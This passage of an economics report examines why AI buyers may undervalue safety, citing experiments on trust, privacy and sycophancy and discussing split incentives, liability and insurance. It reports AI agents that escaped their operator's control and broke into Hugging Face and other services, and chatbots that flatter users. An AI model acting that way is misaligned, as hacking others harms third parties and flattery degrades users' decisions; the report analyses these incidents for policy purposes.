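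People can also trust AI too little. In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid's *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, with advice from an AI that was right about 76 percent of the time. Participants told nothing about its accuracy guessed 67 percent on average. The others received the true figures, with a reminder every time the AI gave advice. Their estimates were closer to the truth, but they used the advice in almost the same way. Even after seeing the advice, participants were right only 66 percent of the time, so most would have done better by following the AI.

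That is discouraging for anyone who hopes publishing error rates will change behaviour, although these participants were deciding whether to take advice, not what to buy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, bids of real money also responded only weakly to errors, falling from 27 to 21 cents as the error rate people saw rose from 10 to 50 percent.

Experience with AI may not help much either. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports three studies with 2,691 people, found that using AI made people worse at judging how much time it saved, and that they then used it more. Noticing a wrong answer that looks right is much harder than measuring time, which anyone can do with a clock.

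### Where the biases should be stronger or weaker

Whether users see a product's failures probably matters more than how often they use it. A programmer whose AI writes code that won't run finds out within seconds. If the code runs but has a security hole, the programmer gets no such signal and may never connect a later break-in with the choice of model. The same buyer could therefore judge a product's crashes accurately but its security very badly. Unfamiliar failures are even harder to judge, because a buyer who has never heard of attacks that use instructions hidden in an email won't think to ask which product resists them better.

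Frequent use and easy switching should weaken the biases when failures are common, but they do little when failures are rare. If one product leaks customer data once in ten years on average and another once in a hundred, a buyer who tries either for a month will almost certainly see no leak.

We should therefore expect γ to be closest to 1 for frequent errors that users can see, and lowest for failures that are rare, invisible or unfamiliar. The experiments so far best support the prediction about visibility, but none measured how much firms would pay for a safer product after learning its true error rate.

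### An experiment on AI buyers

The light bulb experiment's design would work well here. Researchers could recruit several hundred firms that already use an AI product with a safer version available. They would first run both versions on each firm's old requests and count the errors in a blind comparison. Each firm would then say whether it would buy the safer version at each of several extra prices, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of its choices.

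A random half of the firms would next learn their own results in plain terms, such as "Your current version makes 400 errors a month and the other makes 200, and each error costs about $5." The rest would read an equally long text unrelated to the choice. All the firms would then go through the price list again.

The firm in the earlier worked example, with γ of 0.7, would initially pay $500. If ignorance is the whole problem, the information should raise that to the full $800. If the firm still offers $500, slower answers may cost it $500 rather than $200, or it may distrust the figures or have a bias that they don't correct. A free month with the safer version would help tell these explanations apart, because the staff would find out how much the slower answers bothered them.

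Some firms should see the safer version's drawbacks alongside its benefits. Allcott and Taubinsky similarly told some participants about the mercury in CFLs and their slow warm-up, partly to check that people weren't just choosing what they thought the researchers wanted. Other firms should see the results as 98 and 99 percent correct rather than as error counts. If error counts raise willingness to pay and percentages don't, buyers are misreading the percentage scale, much as they misread miles per gallon.

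The researchers could test for present bias by offering some firms a contract that starts today and others one that starts in six months, with payment due at the start of each contract. Present-biased managers would be more willing to choose the safer version when the contract starts in six months.

Participants should be easier to track than they were with cars, where only 22 percent of the dealership customers who completed the first survey also completed the second. The supplier's billing records would show which firms still had the safer version three months later.

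The experiment would work only for failures that are common enough to count, which rules out the rarest disasters.

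## What AI buyers have been willing to pay for

Nobody seems to have offered firms a safer and an ordinary version of the same AI product at different prices and recorded which one they bought. The available evidence comes from smaller and less direct tests. In a few experiments, people made bids or choices with something at stake. A larger number of studies asked about hypothetical subscriptions, and some economists have looked at which models firms use. Nearly all of this evidence concerns benefits to the buyer, such as privacy and accuracy.

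### A guarantee against data leaks

The 610 participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* earned coins worth two cents each. They first chose between a standard basket of products, which paid 20 coins, and one personalised by AI, which paid 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to submit personal data, such as their age and income, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. If it leaked, the seller would charge them 30 coins more for a product in the next stage. Half the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, and the rest knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent.

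Participants then bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak in a second round. As in the bidding experiment described earlier, a random draw set the price.

A 30 percent chance of losing 30 coins is an expected loss of 9 coins, so someone who cared only about average earnings should have bid 9. Someone who disliked risk, or the thought of a leak, could sensibly have bid up to 15. Bidding more made no sense because the standard basket paid 20 coins with no risk, while paying 16 to make the 35-coin basket safe would leave 19.

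Among participants who knew the odds, those who had chosen the AI basket bid 17.3 coins on average, and those who had avoided it bid 13.2. The AI users' average bid was about 1.9 times the expected loss of 9 coins (γ ≈ 1.9). They overpaid even by the more generous standard of 15 coins.

That is weaker evidence against undervaluation than it looks, because the bidding scale ran from 0 to 30 coins and the most it made sense to bid was 15, exactly in the middle. Participants who had no idea what to bid and picked a middling number would have appeared to value the label almost perfectly.

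The bids are also weak evidence of how much people value privacy. For a third of the participants, a lottery rather than a leak decided who had to pay the same surcharge. They bid about as much to avoid the lottery as the others bid to avoid a leak, so people may have bid only to avoid losing coins.

Privacy did matter elsewhere in the experiment. Participants learned the outcome after bidding and could then change their bids. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

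Not knowing the odds of a leak also put people off. When people knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 34 percent of those who would have to submit their age, gender and income chose the AI basket, compared with 56 percent of those who faced the lottery. When everyone knew that the chance was 30 percent, about half chose the AI basket in every group. Even at the worst possible odds, a 50 percent chance of losing 30 coins, the AI basket paid 20 coins on average, as much as the standard one. People who turned it down to avoid a leak of unknown probability were therefore giving up money, on average. Real buyers almost never know the odds of a leak, so some may be too cautious about AI rather than too careless.

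The guarantee in this experiment was much better than any real label because it removed the risk completely and participants had no reason to doubt it. Suppose services with the label still leaked data 10 percent of the time. The expected loss would fall from 9 coins to 3, so the label would be worth 6 coins to someone who cared only about average earnings, but they would need to know the 10 percent figure to work this out. The paper cites research that found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels and apps' actual policies. The loss in the experiment was also immediate and fixed, whereas stolen data may cause trouble years later or never. The bids are therefore better read as an upper limit on what people would pay for a real label.

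### A more accurate tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people bid for a chance to earn 50 cents with an AI tool. Their average bid fell from 27 to 21 cents as the error rate they had seen rose from 10 to 50 percent, which allows a rough estimate of γ for accuracy.

If someone relied entirely on the tool and expected it to keep making errors at the same rate, their expected winnings would have fallen from 45 cents to 25, so they should have cut their bid by 20 cents. The actual cut was 6 cents, which gives a γ of 0.3. The true γ is probably higher, because people who can spot and fix some of the errors lose less from a bad tool. But they would have had to fix 70 percent of the errors for γ to reach 1.

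The two experiments with real bids suggest opposite conclusions. This may be because people bidding for the privacy label knew how many coins a leak would cost them, and half of them knew the exact odds. People bidding for the tool had to judge its accuracy from what they had seen it do, and other experiments have found that people are bad at this. If so, a firm that reads "200 fewer errors a month, at $5 each" may come closer to valuing the product fully than one that only tries it. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and the convenient midpoint of the label's bidding scale could explain much of the contrast.

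### Less flattery

Sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily, give worse advice. If customers enjoy sycophancy, suppliers have a reason to make their products less reliable.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether they do. The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much tax somebody owed, and discussed most of them with a chatbot first. In some conversations the chatbot behaved like an ordinary consumer product, and in others it had instructions to help people feel confident about whatever they were already leaning towards. Those instructions raised the share of its arguments that supported the participant's first leaning from 62 to 77 percent.

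After each conversation, participants said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1 percent of participants, so the stakes were real but tiny. Participants chose to keep the more flattering chatbot 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, they chose to keep GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 points.

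This is mildly reassuring, since participants didn't want more flattery. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as were all 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. Participants couldn't choose a neutral chatbot and didn't have to pay more for less flattery.

Participants may also have had trouble noticing the harm from flattery. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors. The more flattering chatbot seems to have reduced them less, although the difference was not statistically clear in every test. It also left people more certain that they were right, so customers who judged the two chatbots by how confident they felt afterwards would choose the more flattering one.

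A lower-stakes study suggests that people do like some flattery. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people in 52 countries talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Two of the models had extra training on people's past ratings of AI answers, which made them more sycophantic. Participants said they would pay $0.33 and $0.43 a week more for these two than for the original model.

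Flattery probably explains only a small part of that premium. The trained models scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Each extra point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, holding answer length and other measured traits constant, so half a point would account for about 1.1 points of the trained models' total advantage of 4.3 to 5.8. They also gave longer and more specific answers, and specificity was more strongly linked to ratings than sycophancy was.

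Conlon and Schwardmann's result deserves more weight because they deliberately changed how much the chatbot flattered users while keeping the underlying model the same. Both findings could be true if people like a moderate amount of flattery and current products already provide it. A supplier would then gain nothing by adding more, but might lose customers by removing it.

### What people say they would pay for privacy

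The most detailed prices come from a survey about hypothetical subscriptions. Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Each respondent chose six times between two subscription plans and could take neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether humans reviewed the conversations, whether the supplier trained its models on them, and whether the answers contained sponsored content.

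Randomising the features makes it possible to put a price on each of them. A plan without human review was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while each extra dollar a month made a plan about 1 point less likely to be chosen. People therefore behaved as if keeping humans out of their conversations were worth roughly $11 a month. Zou's estimates for the three features are:

| Feature | Average value per month | For tasks that are not sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks |
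|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The order is surprising because public debate has concentrated on training, yet people seem to mind much more that a stranger might read what they wrote. They also valued the two privacy features more for sensitive tasks, which suggests they were not clicking at random.

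The dollar amounts are harder to believe because they depend on how strongly people react to a hypothetical price. If people were twice as sensitive to price when spending real money, the features would stay in the same order, but every figure in the table would halve, and keeping humans out would be worth $5.60.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user would want about $124, but half would accept around $11 or less. A typical user seems unlikely to really pay as much to keep human reviewers out of a chatbot as they would accept to give up all chatbots for a month. Only a quarter of these users had a paid subscription of any kind.

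People's purchases also fall short of their stated concerns. More than 80 percent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how suppliers use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The rest may still have been sincere. Some may never have seen a suitable plan at a reasonable price, and about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

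Zou concludes that the obstacle is a lack of information. Respondents who knew their assistant's training policy used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing the policy predicted tool use more strongly than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale did. But people who already intend to protect themselves are also more likely to look up the policy. Giving car buyers accurate information about fuel costs hardly changed what they bought, so telling people about training policies may not do much more.

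Even if the $11.20 figure were perfectly accurate, we could not infer γ from it. When an error costs a firm $5 in staff time, we can compare what the firm pays to avoid it with what it saves. But nobody knows how much it harms someone when a stranger reads their conversation about a divorce. Part of that harm is the person's dislike of being read, which they are entitled to value however they like. Privacy experiments can therefore show that people want protection, but usually not whether they want too little of it.

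### Trust and control

Zou also asked people which suppliers they trusted. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54 and 78 percent. Zou interprets this as people coming to trust an assistant by using it, but people may also choose assistants they already trust, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If trust comes mainly from use, preventing rare data breaches will do little to build it, because few customers ever experience one.

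People's willingness to delegate to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, seems to depend more on trust than on worries about privacy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about jobs they might hand over to an agent, such as booking travel or managing money. People who trusted the agent more were willing to hand over more, but concern about privacy had no separate link with willingness to delegate once the researchers accounted for other factors.

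Many respondents wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say, which suggests demand for agents that stay within their instructions. But the survey asked what people would pay to have the job done, not what they would pay for this control, so we don't know whether they would pay more for it or put up with approving each step.

Other choice experiments have so far provided little evidence on prices. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (*Demand for Conversational AI*, 2026) found that privacy affected demand in a study of 1,989 Americans, across uses from office work to romance. Two larger trials were still under way at their last registration and had posted no results by mid-2026. Lee and Yang (*Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, 2026) planned to offer about 5,000 Americans assistants that differ in performance, price and whether a company or a public body provides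 them. Benedetti and Blasco (*How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, 2026) intended to show 2,310 students in six European countries plans that vary in price, accuracy and privacy. The student trial would be especially useful because it could show how much students would pay for accuracy as well as privacy.

### What firms' use of AI reveals

Firms' choices involve real money, but it is hard to tell what they are paying for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models. They found that open-source models, which other companies can host and sell, cost 90 percent less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Yet they report, in a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, that open-source models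 consistently account for less than 30 percent of the tokens used.

A firm that spends $1,000 on a closed model could therefore get similar measured intelligence for about $100. If the firm knows this and still prefers the closed model, it must value the model's other advantages at $900 or more. Those might include fewer errors on the firm's own work, better security, more dependable service or avoiding the trouble of switching. Safety could account for most of the $900 or none of it. If the firm has never looked at the alternatives, its spending doesn't show that it values these advantages at $900.

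*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, also found that customers care about more than capability and price. No model dominated any price level, as one would if customers simply bought the most capable model at each price. Different versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model took customers from one another but not from other companies' models. The paper does not establish which differences between models matter to customers.

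*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens produced with OpenRouter, suggests, based on heavy use of expensive models, that customers will pay more for a model that is significantly better or has a "trust advantage". The usage data can't separate those two explanations, so a firm that pays extra for a model that is both more capable and more trusted may be paying only for the capability.

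The test proposed earlier would isolate safety by comparing how much use falls after bad news about a model's errors with how much it falls after a price rise. Demirer and colleagues provide a preliminary estimate of the response to price. They find a short-run price elasticity just above one, which means that a small price rise reduces use by a slightly larger percentage.

Suppose customers each spend $3,000 a month on a model, and an evaluator reveals that it makes 200 more errors a month for each customer than they thought. If each error costs $5, the extra errors cost each customer $1,000 a month, which is equivalent to a price rise of a third. With an elasticity of one, a price rise that large would cut use by 25 percent. If use falls by that much after the evaluator's report, γ is 1. If it falls by only 9 percent, customers are reacting as they would to a price rise of 10 percent, or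 $300, and γ is 0.3.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate like this for a real safety incident. Making one is difficult partly because customers may be slow to leave even when they take the news seriously. Demirer and colleagues find that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, and switching takes work. But the same inertia slows their response to a price rise, so the comparison could still be fair if researchers measured both over the same period.

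Surveys of individual users can't fill this gap, because people who use AI at work often don't pay for it. In Zou's survey, an employer or school provided 72 percent of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot. An employee might gladly pay $11 a month to avoid human review, even if the manager who signs the contract has never considered it.

### Protection for other people

None of these studies measures how much buyers would pay to protect third parties. The privacy label protected the bidder, and the features in Zou's hypothetical plans protected the subscriber. The closest evidence is a ranking of ethical principles.

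Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of AI systems. Each participant imagined using the systems for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and made 11 choices. The description of each system listed four ethical principles, from a set of 11, that its developers had designed it to follow, but no price.

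Privacy came first, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The differences were modest. The results imply that if two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, about 56 percent of people would choose the one with privacy.

The two lowest-ranked principles are also among those that benefit the user least. Avoiding harm came fifth overall, but it mattered more to people who imagined medical treatment, where they would be the ones harmed. We would expect this pattern if buyers care mostly about their own protection. But it is weak evidence of how buyers feel about AI misuse, because a person unmoved by the word "solidarity" might care a lot about whether a chatbot helps someone defraud pensioners.

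Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47 percent, showed almost no preference among the principles, apart from a slight one for responsibility. The researchers suggest that these people trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about the details. Some may just have rushed through the paid survey, since careless answers would also look like indifference. Only 8 percent fell into a group that put avoiding harm far above everything else.

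A choice experiment could directly test whether buyers will pay to protect others by including a feature such as "refuses to help with fraud against other people" and varying the price. It would also need to state how often the system refuses harmless requests, since participants would otherwise not see the feature's main drawback. Neither of the two registered trials lists such a feature.

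## Harm that falls on someone other than the buyer

Buyers with a low γ neglect a benefit to themselves. But even a perfectly attentive buyer may refuse the safer product if the benefit goes to someone else. That person may be someone the buyer deals with, such as a tenant, an employee or a patient, who could in principle bargain for a better product, or a stranger who has no chance to bargain.

### Landlords and tenants

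In most rented homes the landlord chooses the refrigerator and the tenant pays for the electricity. This is the standard example of split incentives, where one person chooses the product and another pays its running costs. The landlord could recover the cost of an efficient refrigerator through higher rent, but only if tenants believed it would save them money, and they have little evidence of how much it would save. Even the previous tenant's bills are a poor guide, because that tenant may have used the appliances more or less than the new one will.

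*Evaluating the Slow Adoption of Energy Efficient Investments* (Davis 2012) measured the effect with a national survey of about 4,200 American households that paid their own energy bills. Among households with similar incomes, family sizes and climates, renters were 6.7 percentage points less likely than homeowners to have a refrigerator with Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances. For dishwashers the difference was 9.5 points. These differences are large because only about a quarter of households had such appliances.

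The potential energy savings were small, though. If renters had owned efficient appliances and light bulbs as often as homeowners did, their energy use would have fallen by about half of 1 percent. That would have saved them $93 million a year, or roughly $3 per household.

Split incentives may not explain even that much. Davis also looked at renters whose landlords paid for the energy, which gave the landlords good reason to buy efficient appliances. Those renters were 7.4 percentage points less likely than homeowners to have an efficient refrigerator. Davis points out that they mostly lived in small flats in older buildings, and that there are fewer efficient models among small refrigerators. Landlords may also buy cheap appliances for other reasons, such as expecting tenants to treat them roughly.

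Split incentives should affect insulation more than appliances, because a tenant can read the label on a dishwasher but can't see inside a wall. In *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption*, Gillingham, Harding and Rapson (2012) used a 2003 survey of California homes and found that homes whose owners lived in them and paid for the heating were 20 percent more likely to have attic insulation and 13 percent more likely to have wall insulation. Yet even with assumptions chosen to make the effect large, they calculated that split incentives raise home gas use by at most 2 percent and electricity use by at most 1 percent. *The split incentives energy efficiency problem* combines their results and Davis's with new estimates, and concludes that renters use about 2.7 percent more energy overall.

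European studies find effects of a similar size. *Split-incentives in energy efficiency investments?* (Singhal, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) compared online advertisements for German flats. Rented flats were on average up to 6 percent less efficient than flats for sale to owner-occupiers, a difference that costs a tenant at most about €25 a year. *Split incentives and energy efficiency investment* (Aydın, Eichholtz and colleagues, 2026) used data on 3.8 million Dutch homes to follow households that switched from renting their home to owning it. Their gas use fell by about 2 percent on average, and by as much as 5 percent after nine years, but their electricity use did not change. The Dutch study is the most convincing of these because the same people lived in the same building before and after the switch.

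By contrast, Gerarden and colleagues cite an estimate that split incentives could affect 35 percent of American home energy use. The number of people exposed to the problem is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does. AI has few equivalents to the building codes and efficiency standards that already apply to most homes, and Gerarden and colleagues warn that the problem might be worse without those rules.

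### When someone else chooses the AI

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to summarise patients' records. Nurses catch most of its mistakes in unpaid overtime, and patients suffer from the rest. A safer version would prevent 200 errors a month that cost $5 each, but the hospital bears only $1 of each $5. It will pay at most $200 a month for an improvement worth $1,000, even if it calculates the benefit correctly.

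Employees are in a similar position when their employer chooses the chatbot, and so are an app's users when its maker chooses the model behind it. This is common. Employers and schools, for example, provide most of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot. But that share, like the 35 percent for energy, measures only exposure.

The damage could be greater than in housing even if AI buyers behave exactly like landlords. An Energy Star refrigerator used about 15 percent less energy than an ordinary one, so when 6.7 percent of homes go without one, total refrigerator energy use rises by only about 1 percent. An AI system that halves the error rate is a much bigger improvement, so the same 6.7-point shortfall would leave users with 3 to 4 percent more errors.

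Much depends on whether users can see the difference and act on it. In Davis's survey, the gap between renters and owners almost disappeared for room air conditioners, which tenants often buy themselves and take with them when they move. An employee who distrusts the company's chatbot may be able to use another one, but a patient can't choose which model summarises her records and probably doesn't know that a model is being used.

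Information can help here if it reaches the person who bears the harm. Gillingham, Harding and Rapson suggest making landlords state in the lease how good the insulation is, so that tenants can offer more rent for a warmer flat or look elsewhere. An app maker that had to tell users how often its model failed would face similar pressure from them.

Split incentives also arise inside firms. Gerarden and colleagues describe Green Lights, a programme that gave companies technical help with their lighting. The companies then installed cost-saving lights they could have installed years before. One reason they hadn't was that one division would have paid for the lights while another got the savings. The same thing could happen if the IT department pays for a company's AI while customer service deals with the complaints. The company can fix that itself by charging the IT department for the complaints.

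### Harm to strangers

Unlike a tenant, who has a lease with the landlord, someone who breathes a passing car's exhaust has no agreement with the driver. Several kinds of harm from AI also fall on people who have no agreement with the buyer. A fraudster might use a chatbot to write convincing emails to pensioners. A programmer might accept insecure code from an AI system and pass it on to a client, whose customers later lose their data. An AI agent might escape its operator's control and attack someone else's computers.

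That last one happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that its agents had also breached several other services. The agents reportedly took the answers to a test of hacking ability, a fairly harmless loss.

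Giving buyers better information can't prevent this kind of harm. A customer who knew the exact chance that an agent would break into another company would also know that the other company would bear the loss. Harm can also happen before an AI system has any customers. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate over responsibility now includes harm that AI systems cause during testing.

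Economists therefore usually start by putting a price on the harm, as a Pigouvian tax on fuel does. The government then doesn't need to know whether a safer product, less use or more checking is the cheapest way to reduce the harm.

But the price has to reach the person who makes the decision. If a carbon tax raises only the tenant's heating bill, the landlord may go on buying inefficient boilers, so Davis thinks a carbon price might need efficiency standards alongside it. Singhal and colleagues note that Germany splits the cost of its carbon price on heating fuel between landlord and tenant. Japan makes the operator of a vending machine, rather than the owner of the site, pay for the machine's electricity.

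Carbon is also easier to price than harm from AI, because every gallon of petrol releases about the same amount of it. Most AI answers harm nobody, and there is no way to tell beforehand which ones will. So the harm has to be priced either afterwards, through the courts, or in advance, through an insurance premium that reflects the average risk.

### Liability as a price

If a court makes a firm compensate the people its AI harms, their loss becomes part of the firm's loss per error, p. In the earlier worked example, the firm refused to pay an extra $1,200 for a version that prevented 200 errors a month, because it bore only $5 of the $8 that each error cost. With full liability, it would bear all $8, and the safer version would be worth $1,400 to it after subtracting the $200 hidden cost.

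This works only if victims claim, and few people will sue over $3. If one victim in four gets compensation, the firm's expected cost per error rises to only $5.75, and the safer version is worth $950 to the firm. The firm would buy it only if it expected to compensate more than two-thirds of its victims. Courts could make up the difference by awarding $12 to the one victim in four who succeeds, but they would have to know how many others never came forward.

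Making the seller liable can have the same effect. The seller would owe outsiders $1,200 for the 400 errors the ordinary version causes each month, and $600 for the safer version's 200. If the seller passed these costs on in full, the extra price of the safer version would fall from $1,200 to $600, and the firm would buy it. But the firm would then have less reason to catch errors that harm outsiders. People take less care when somebody else pays. In the California survey, households that paid for their own heating were 16 percent more likely to change the heating setting at night than those that did not.

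Some harms cost more than the firm that causes them can pay. A firm worth $10 million has no more to fear from a $10 billion judgment than from a $10 million one. The biggest AI suppliers can pay far more than most of their customers, which is an argument for making the suppliers liable instead of the customers.

The cause can also be hard to prove. OpenAI had its own records and still needed nearly a week to work out that it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A pensioner who gets a fraudulent email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that liability can deal with a case like OpenAI's but not with AI agents that have no owner.

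### The law in late 2026

A victim suing under the ordinary rule of negligence has to show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, so the victim only has to show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm and, usually, that a product was defective.

European law is moving towards strict liability for AI. EU consumers have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. From 9 December 2026, a 2024 directive extends these rules to software, including AI. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that makers can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to provide security updates, while they control the software. Enforcement may be uneven at first. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put its bill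 before parliament.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that, under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from their AI agents.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and one Green member wants the law to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, although parts of the Act are not yet in force.

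American law is less settled. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face wants a way to hold companies accountable but said Hugging Face would not sue for now. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

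Porcaro thinks courts already have a suitable rule. American law imposes strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, which remain dangerous however careful people are. He would put advanced AI in that category. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and could push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last two are plausible, because developers who give a model away have no revenue from it to pay damages, and a supplier that is liable for what its customers do may prefer to run that kind of business itself.

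### Insurance as a price

Insurance could turn an uncertain future loss into a premium paid today. The firm from earlier faces a tiny risk of a $10 million disaster. Its expected loss is $4,000 a month, or $2,000 with the safer version, but it would need centuries to learn this from its own experience.

An insurer with 10,000 such customers would learn much faster. It would pay for about 48 disasters a year if they all used the ordinary version and 24 if they all used the safer one. It could then charge users of the ordinary version $2,000 a month more, and even a manager who knew nothing about AI would see from the invoice how much the safer version would save on insurance. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite a precedent in commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements.

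But this calculation assumes that the disasters are independent. If all 10,000 firms rely on the same model, a single flaw could cause disasters at all of them in the same week and leave the insurer owing $100 billion. In a smaller example from *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line could approve an entire defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers also have little data on past losses for setting premiums.

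Many American insurers have responded by excluding the risk. Business policies used to cover AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the industry's standard forms, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that remove cover for harm from generative AI. The broadest one excludes injuries, property damage and advertising claims. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use these clauses or their own versions.

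Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across the country by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. The records come from filings with state regulators, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover. When insurers excluded cyberattacks from the same policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance, but no comparable state-approved product was available for AI. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

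A firm whose insurance excludes AI-related claims has more reason to want safer AI, because it must pay for any losses itself. But the exclusion doesn't help it find out which product is safer. Under the broadest clause, a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project, however good the AI was. If the builder can't afford the damages, the victim goes unpaid.

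Even a thriving insurance market would pass on only the costs that the law already places on the insured. If a firm doesn't have to pay for harm to strangers, its insurer has no reason to charge for it.

### Do sellers already bear the harm?

There is a good case that sellers already bear much of the harm, even without new laws. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have promised to cover customers' losses without limit to keep up sales. Such a promise gives a supplier a strong reason to prevent errors. Experienced property buyers also seem able to protect themselves. Gerarden and colleagues cite research on commercial buildings that found little sign of owners hiding poor efficiency from buyers or tenants.

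Reputation matters as well. The data that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face were of little value, but OpenAI has since faced weeks of bad publicity, a lawsuit and a European Commission investigation.

This argument is convincing for harm to large customers and harm that makes the news, but much weaker for other harm. A promise to cover a customer's losses helps a stranger only if the stranger can make the customer pay, so it too depends on liability law. Contracts can also leave losses with the customer, as JPMorgan's approach does. A supplier whose model writes a thousand fraudulent emails loses no reputation if nobody can trace them. The company filings discussed earlier fit this pattern, since they usually mentioned the risk of system failures but hardly ever harm to society at large.

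### How much of AI safety the analogy covers

The research on the energy efficiency gap is about savings that go to the buyer, so it applies only to the part of AI safety that protects the buyer. In the example above, the firm bears $5 of the $8 that each error costs. If its γ were 0.7, it would take only $3.50 of that $5 into account. Correcting this mistake would raise the figure to $5, and making the firm pay for harm to outsiders would raise it to $8.

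The private share varies with the kind of safety, and nobody has measured it for AI as a whole. The best clue is the study described earlier of 499 generative AI incidents, most of which harmed people who weren't using the system. External harm could be a minor part of the problem only if news coverage enormously overrepresented such incidents.

Drivers who save fuel for their own benefit also pollute less. With AI, the features that benefit the buyer are often different from those that protect other people. A firm that learns how much wrong answers cost it may switch to a more accurate model, but that model may be no better at refusing to help fraudsters, and may even write more convincing emails for them.

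## Labels and what they can measure

A firm willing to pay for the safer of two AI products still has to know which one it is. Any supplier can call its product safe, whether or not it is. If the firm can't check, it may buy the ordinary product even if it gives full weight to future savings.

### Lemons

In a 1970 article about used cars, the economist George Akerlof pointed out that the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. *Information failures and energy labelling in large purchase decisions* (Petrov and Denny, 2025) applies his argument to energy, where the seller of an inefficient product has a reason to hide its inefficiency. The same argument applies to AI.

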